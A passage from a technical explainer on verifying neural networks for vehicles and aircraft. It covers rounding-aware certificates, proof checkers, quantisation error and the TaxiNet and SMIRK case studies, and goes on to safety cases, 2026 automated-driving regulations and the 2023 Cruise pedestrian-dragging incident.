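A verifier that is sound in theory may be unsound in practice, and none of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was sound for every deployment. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network rounds its calculations and the verifier would still be analysing a different network.

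Interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier adds in the same fixed order and at the same precision as that network, and rounds its bounds outwards. If the order varies or is unknown, the bounds can miss a possible output. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. The standard bound on rounding error avoids this search because it holds for every order, but it is often much larger than the actual error.

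### Certificates with an allowance for rounding

Murray uses that error bound to certify networks as they run. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how much the correct label's lead can change per unit of change in the image. If the image may change by up to ε, the certificate requires

computed lead − *L* × ε − *E₁* − *E₂* > 0

*E₁* bounds the rounding error in the lead for the test image, and *E₂* bounds it for every image within ε of that image. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for networks that run in single precision.

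| Data set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, bounds tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

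Allowing for rounding only slightly reduces the number of inputs certified, except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are very large relative to ε. Network size doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 loss, because a network with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points on the 62-class character task. Each check takes milliseconds on a laptop. The method certifies no inputs in half precision.

The older verifier ERAN can also account for rounding. On four of five image networks, it kept only 1% to 70% of the results it achieved with exact arithmetic, even though Murray counted its rounding errors leniently. Murray's method kept at least 98% on four networks and 77% on CIFAR-10.

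Murray used a theorem prover to check the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. The program handles only fully connected networks, and the theory does not yet cover merged operations or low-precision accelerators, which are common in vehicle computers.

### Verifying the program itself

A more direct approach is to treat the network as ordinary software. Software verifiers already analyse C programs using the computer's rounding rules. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification tasks with known answers. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 weights. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per task.

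On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%, and left the rest undecided. They solved 42% of the tasks about individual layers, but only 3% of those about networks trained for control problems such as balancing a pole. CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but also gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 without an error. (Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, but tested it unchanged.)

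ESBMC has not improved steadily between versions. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks and got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong. For now, engineers can use tools like ESBMC to prove properties of a small piece of network code, but not of a camera network with millions of weights. A proof about C code also relies on the compiler to preserve the arithmetic.

### Integer networks

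Integer addition is exact as long as no sum exceeds the available range, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. Fixed-point arithmetic uses integers by storing each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to practically sound verification, since its rounding error has a known limit.

An engineer can verify the integer network directly, but exact methods for this are slow and scale poorly, according to Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*. They instead calculate how far the quantised network can depart from the original. In a hidden layer, each quantised neuron computes

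output = clamp(round(sum), 0, *C*)

where "clamp" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above *C* with *C*. The method encloses this staircase-shaped function between two parallel lines, much as linear relaxation encloses a ReLU. It passes a set of inputs through both networks and bounds the difference between their outputs.

For the two smallest sets of inputs to the ACAS Xu networks, the more precise of the two methods gave error bounds 70% to 85% narrower than an earlier tool's, in 65% to 80% less time. The earlier tool gave tighter bounds for larger sets. The simpler method was nearly 300 times faster than the earlier tool on average. An engineer can use the error bound from either method as the δ in the margin check, and so transfer a proof about the original network to the quantised one.

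### Proofs that another program can check

A bug or a rounding error in the verifier can also produce a false proof, as happened in VNN-COMP. Some verifiers therefore output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

The earlier two-neuron example, *y* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) + ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*) with inputs between 0 and 1, shows how a checker can verify a certificate without searching for a proof. A certificate for *y* ≤ 1 can use the same split into two cases. If *x₁* ≥ *x₂*, then *y* = *x₁* − *x₂*. The certificate lists the number by which to multiply each known limit, here 1 for both *x₁* ≤ 1 and −*x₂* ≤ 0. The checker adds the multiplied limits and gets *y* ≤ 1, which rules out a counterexample with *y* > 1. It does the same for *x₁* ≤ *x₂* and confirms that the two cases cover every input.

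In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a proof checker they built for the verifier Marabou. It uses exact arithmetic, and they formally proved its core correct. It accepted all 90 proofs about a robot navigation network but averaged about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

Large certificates are another obstacle, because proving a hard property can require an enormous number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for removing unnecessary steps. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a simplified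 network and separately proving that the result also holds for the original.

A certificate protects against errors in the verifier, but it usually applies to the ideal network rather than the deployed one. *TorchLean* addresses both problems by defining the network once, in the proof assistant Lean. The same definition is used to run the network, calculate bounds and check certificates from other tools, in either exact or 32-bit arithmetic. The proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, so George and colleagues explicitly assume that these are correct.

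### What tests on the target computer add

Engineers can run the same images through a reference version of the network and through the car's computer, then compare the outputs. This exposes export mistakes, wrong data preparation and unexpected changes after an update. It also measures the typical numerical error on the car's chip. Tools such as FPRev, which *TAO* describes, can determine the order in which particular hardware and software add numbers.

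These tests cannot establish a limit for all inputs. Suppose the largest difference over 10,000 randomly chosen images is 0.0001. By the zero-failure rule, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of similar images exceed it. At ten images a second, a larger difference could still occur about every five and a half minutes. Murray combines measurements with proof. A double-precision run tightens the error bounds around a particular test image, but a mathematical argument has to extend them to all the images nearby.

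A proof about the deployed network becomes feasible when the execution order is fixed and documented, because the verifier can then use the same order, precision and rounding rules as the car. Fixing the order can slow the network down, since the fastest parallel routines often don't guarantee a fixed order. The manufacturer also has to control the compiler, software libraries and chip as carefully as the weights. If a compiler update merges a multiplication with the addition that follows, the chip rounds once instead of twice, and engineers have to check the proof again even though nobody retrained the network.

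## Combining the methods on one system and in a safety case

Simulation, hardware tests and proofs can each cover what the others miss, but only if they concern the same system and requirement. Two research systems have enough published evidence to show how well combining them works: TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway, and SMIRK, which brakes a car for pedestrians.

### TaxiNet: the search for failures

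Boeing developed TaxiNet as an experiment for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a hand-written controller steers accordingly. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane, using Scenic and VerifAI. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing didn't tell them which images it had used for training, so they couldn't target known gaps. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and 30° off course, they relaxed the requirement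 so that it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

The aircraft did this in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The starting positions were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary taxiing.

Plotting the results against each parameter revealed three problems. TaxiNet did badly in early-morning light, veered off where another runway crosses and the markings disappear, and behaved erratically on clear afternoons. The testers noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in the camera image shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped. They also reran the failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then passed, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

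Fremont and colleagues next retrained the network on new simulated images, without increasing their number.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

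The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. The researchers also trained the random-conditions version further on 20% more images, all of the crossing. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73%, while the same number of extra images from random conditions raised it to 85%. A team that retested only the crossing could have missed the overall decline.

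Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The test conditions also came from much the same range as those in the new training images, so the results provide little evidence of how the system would perform at night, in snow or at another airport.

### TaxiNet: the proof

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved properties of a small network for the same task. Its input is a greyscale picture of only 8 by 16 pixels, but that is still too many values to split into cases, so they replaced the camera with a learned image generator:

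1. They collected 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway.
2. They trained a generator to produce such an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two free numbers, which represent variation such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
3. They joined the generator to the driving network, which gave one network with four inputs.
4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each.
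5. From those bounds they calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next.

The proof covers an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway that extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. When the analysis started with every position on the runway and every heading within 10°, the set of possible states shrank to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there indefinitely. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, probably because it has too little room to turn.

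The 200-metre stretch began about 300 metres down the runway, while the crossing where TaxiNet failed is at about 1,450 metres. Katz and colleagues also left other weather and times of day to future work. The simulated search therefore found failures in conditions that the proof excluded, though the proof covers every position and heading in its range. Together, the two results don't make a safety argument for one aircraft, because they concern different networks and different limits on distance from the centreline (1.5 and 10 metres).

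| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows make the original TaxiNet unreliable | Simulated runs with and without shadows | X-Plane's shadows resemble real ones |
| The best retrained version succeeds in 86% of runs | Random simulated runs | The chosen conditions are representative |
| The small network keeps the aircraft on the runway | Closed-loop proof | The generator covers the images that matter, and the aircraft follows the equations |

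Katz and colleagues tested the generator by calculating how close it could come to each training image. They measured the difference on a scale where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. This check showed that an alternative generator had failed to learn large parts of the runway markings. It cannot reveal a missing crossing, because the training images all came from the same 200 metres. A generated image that closely matches a real one may also lead to different steering.

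Cofer and colleagues published a runtime-assurance design for learning-based taxiing in 2020, but neither the failure search nor the proof included a monitor, a real aircraft or its on-board computer.

Later researchers have mostly improved the calculation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses two control steps together and obtains a proof with coarser cells. Analysing each step separately failed with those cells. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) simplifies TaxiNet's output to five ranges of position and three of heading. The middle position range extends 1.6 metres to either side of the centreline, so it is slightly too wide to check Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres.

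In their proof that allowed for bounded perception errors, Lin and colleagues also found that one controller reacted so strongly to the aircraft's estimated position that a wrong estimate could make it over-correct and steer the aircraft off the runway. Testing with perfect estimates, as in the VerifAI study, would not reveal this weakness.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that the images remain the difficult part. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still uses the combined generator and network as a benchmark. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) measures how faithful a newer kind of image model is on taxiing, but runs its verification only on emergency braking, which it treats as the problem still to be solved.

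### SMIRK: a braking system with a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, together with its code and data. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real car. Its ODD is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

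The radar starts the process when an object is less than four seconds from a collision. A YOLO-family neural network with about 7.5 million weights then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

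The monitor can therefore block braking, whereas the monitors described earlier trigger a safe reaction. Borg and colleagues wanted to prevent "ghost braking", a needless emergency stop that the driver has no chance to counteract. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but a monitor that can block braking can also cause such misses.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The developers trained it on pictures of pedestrians, so it should reconstruct other objects badly, and a large reconstruction error marks an object as unfamiliar. When the monitor received the whole picture, the background obscured the differences, so SMIRK gives it only the part around the detected object. The monitor was also unreliable at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. Once it rejects an object,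 the rejection lasts for the whole encounter.

A separate team tested the network and monitor on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

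Without the monitor, the network exceeded the limit on false detections. The monitor brought false detections within the limit, but the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Both figures meet the limit on missed pedestrians, so SMIRK passed.

SMIRK had a problem with one kind of pedestrian that the totals don't show. The test images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, in almost equal numbers. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were images of the worker. If the three also appeared equally often at that distance, SMIRK missed about 8.5% of the worker's images there, above the 7% limit. The training images included no construction worker, so the monitor may have rejected the images because the work clothes were unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues examined children as the most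 troublesome group and found that SMIRK met the limits for them, but the published counts suggest that the worker was more troublesome.

At the next level of testing, SMIRK ran in a closed loop in the simulator, in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 in which a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid crossed the road. The testers ran each scenario once as designed and once with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. By the zero-failure rule, even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent, they would only show that SMIRK brakes in less than 11% of such encounters. Tests with simple shapes are also weak evidence of how it would respond to deer or plastic bags.

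In the designed pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK always braked and avoided 23 of 25 collisions. The two runs that ended in a collision still passed, because the requirement is only that SMIRK start braking. In one of them, a pedestrian ran towards the car, which had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her. Braking must have begun almost at the moment of impact. The test measured the delay only from the radar's alert, so it would not reveal a late alert.

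The closed-loop tests did not expose the problem with the worker, who appeared in four of the 25 scenarios. Even if the monitor wrongly rejected him in 8.5% of encounters, all four tests would still pass about 70% of the time. The scenarios also cannot cover every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, too many for 25 scenarios.

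The image tests provide the evidence about the worker, but only the closed-loop tests showed that SMIRK can detect a pedestrian and still hit her. The closed-loop tests also help to interpret the image results. Many "false detections" were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes around them, so braking for them is correct.

The safety case contains no proof about the network, because Borg and colleagues considered formal methods less mature for a model this complex. It contains no tests on vehicle hardware either. It assumes that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements and that the simulator is good enough for the task. The developers acknowledge that all pedestrians had the same radar signature, that the images contained few other objects, and that they had not systematically analysed how the case would transfer to a real vehicle.

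### The parts of a safety case

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York that produces 34 documents or data sets as evidence. Every safety case has the same basic parts. The *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops before it hits a stationary lorry". The *argument* explains why certain sub-claims together make the claim true. The *evidence* is the test results, proofs and reviews that support the sub-claims. The *assumptions* are the conditions that the argument needs but the evidence doesn't establish.

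In this example, a car approaches a stationary lorry at up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a neural network and a separate monitor both check for obstacles. The claim is that on a dry, level motorway, the car fails to stop in time in fewer than 5 in 10,000 such encounters. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Limit on failures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
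| A car that starts to react 84 m away stops in time | Proof from the equations of motion | None | It holds its speed until the brakes work |
| If either detector reports the lorry, the software commands full braking | Proof about the switching code | None | The compiler and chip run the code correctly |
| At least one detector reports the lorry by 84 m | 30,000 random simulated encounters without a joint miss | 1 in 10,000 | The simulated encounters and images are realistic |
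| The brakes work fully within 0.3 s of the report | 10,000 hardware-in-the-loop runs under full load, none slower | 3 in 10,000 | The rig matches the production car |
| The brakes achieve at least 6 m/s² | 30 track stops averaging 8 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | Stops follow a normal distribution, and the tyres are like those tested |

The car can fail only if at least one sub-claim fails, so the limits add up to 5 in 10,000. This total holds even if the failures have a common cause. But each of the three statistical limits has 95% confidence, so engineers can be only 85% confident that all three hold.

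Laying out the argument this way helps to decide what to test next. Ten times as many simulated encounters would reduce the total only from 5 to about 4 in 10,000. Three times as many rig runs would reduce it to 3 in 10,000, and would take about 170 more hours if each run takes 30 seconds.

It also lets a reviewer challenge specific assumptions. The first row assumes that the car holds its speed for 0.3 seconds, but the network might accelerate the car during that time, which would raise the distance to 89 metres, as in the Simplex example. The manufacturer can use the larger distance and repeat the affected tests, or block acceleration whenever either detector reports an obstacle.

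No row relies on a proof about the detection network. Local robustness proofs could support the third row, but they would not replace the 30,000 encounters. A complete safety case would also need a branch about needless braking, which SMIRK's developers considered so important that they gave the monitor a veto.

### What current rules require

The UN forum's vote in June 2026 produced two instruments, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. An approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the reviewer can be a designated assessor under the GTR, and describes the standard as at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

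Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a forum session. Sidley notes that the draft GTR has no numerical performance requirements. The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the required simulations and driving tests cannot establish that this holds in every case. The manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and the authority has to judge whether a figure such as 5 in 10,000 is good enough.

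In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022, at first only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment opens the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking and adds specific tests. In one, testers place the smallest object that the system has to detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its operational design domain (ODD), and the authority can demand more and sets the pass criteria. The system must avoid all collisions with anything in its path in the direction of driving, which a few tests cannot show.

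Under ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers make an assurance argument about the AI system and choose suitable verification methods themselves. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published for comment its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). The proposed rules build on guidance in which formal methods are one possible way to show that a trained model is robust.

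| Rule | Status | Formal verification of networks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026 | Not required; usable as evidence in the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | In force | Not required; approval relies on documents, audits and tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Optional |
| EASA's proposals | Not yet binding | Accepted as one possible method |

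A manufacturer can therefore get a driverless car approved without proving anything about its neural networks. Closed-loop proofs have so far covered only small networks, so a general requirement for them would in effect ban camera-based driving. Proofs about the switching code or the stopping distance are much more feasible, and a regulator could reasonably ask for them.

The GTR doesn't automatically become national law; each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to the Federal Register notice on the draft. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the GTR into its regulations, though the text may influence American regulators. The UN text will also change. An October outlook summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the suitability of safety cases and the generation of evidence among the items that need more work.

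### A failure that only the road revealed

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the next month. According to its report to the US regulator NHTSA (recall 23E-086), the collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it is. In this case, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is meant to be the safe response because it gets a damaged car out of traffic. Here it injured someone, as nobody had designed the fallback to be safe with a person under the car.

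Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have occurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one, so test driving could easily miss it. A simulation campaign would have found it only if an engineer had thought of a pedestrian on the ground beneath the car, or if a search could generate that scenario. The simulator would also have had to reproduce what the sensors detect there.

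Monitoring in service is the last chance to find such failures. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and revise their hazard analysis accordingly. The vehicles must also record the data investigators need to reconstruct an event. In the US, operators of driverless vehicles have had to report crashes since 2021, and in 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue a streamlined version of the scheme for three years.

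This works only if the reports are complete. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Monitoring can also test a safety case's assumptions before anyone gets hurt. In the lorry example, the fleet can log every braking delay above 0.3 seconds, every hard stop on dry asphalt with a deceleration below 6 m/s², and every encounter in which only one detector reports an obstacle. If the monitor catches 99% of the network's misses, the fleet records 99 disagreements for every obstacle that both miss, so engineers can notice a deteriorating network long before it shows up in crash statistics. To find the obstacles that both detectors miss, they have to rely on crashes, sudden interventions or a review of recordings in which the car reported nothing unusual.
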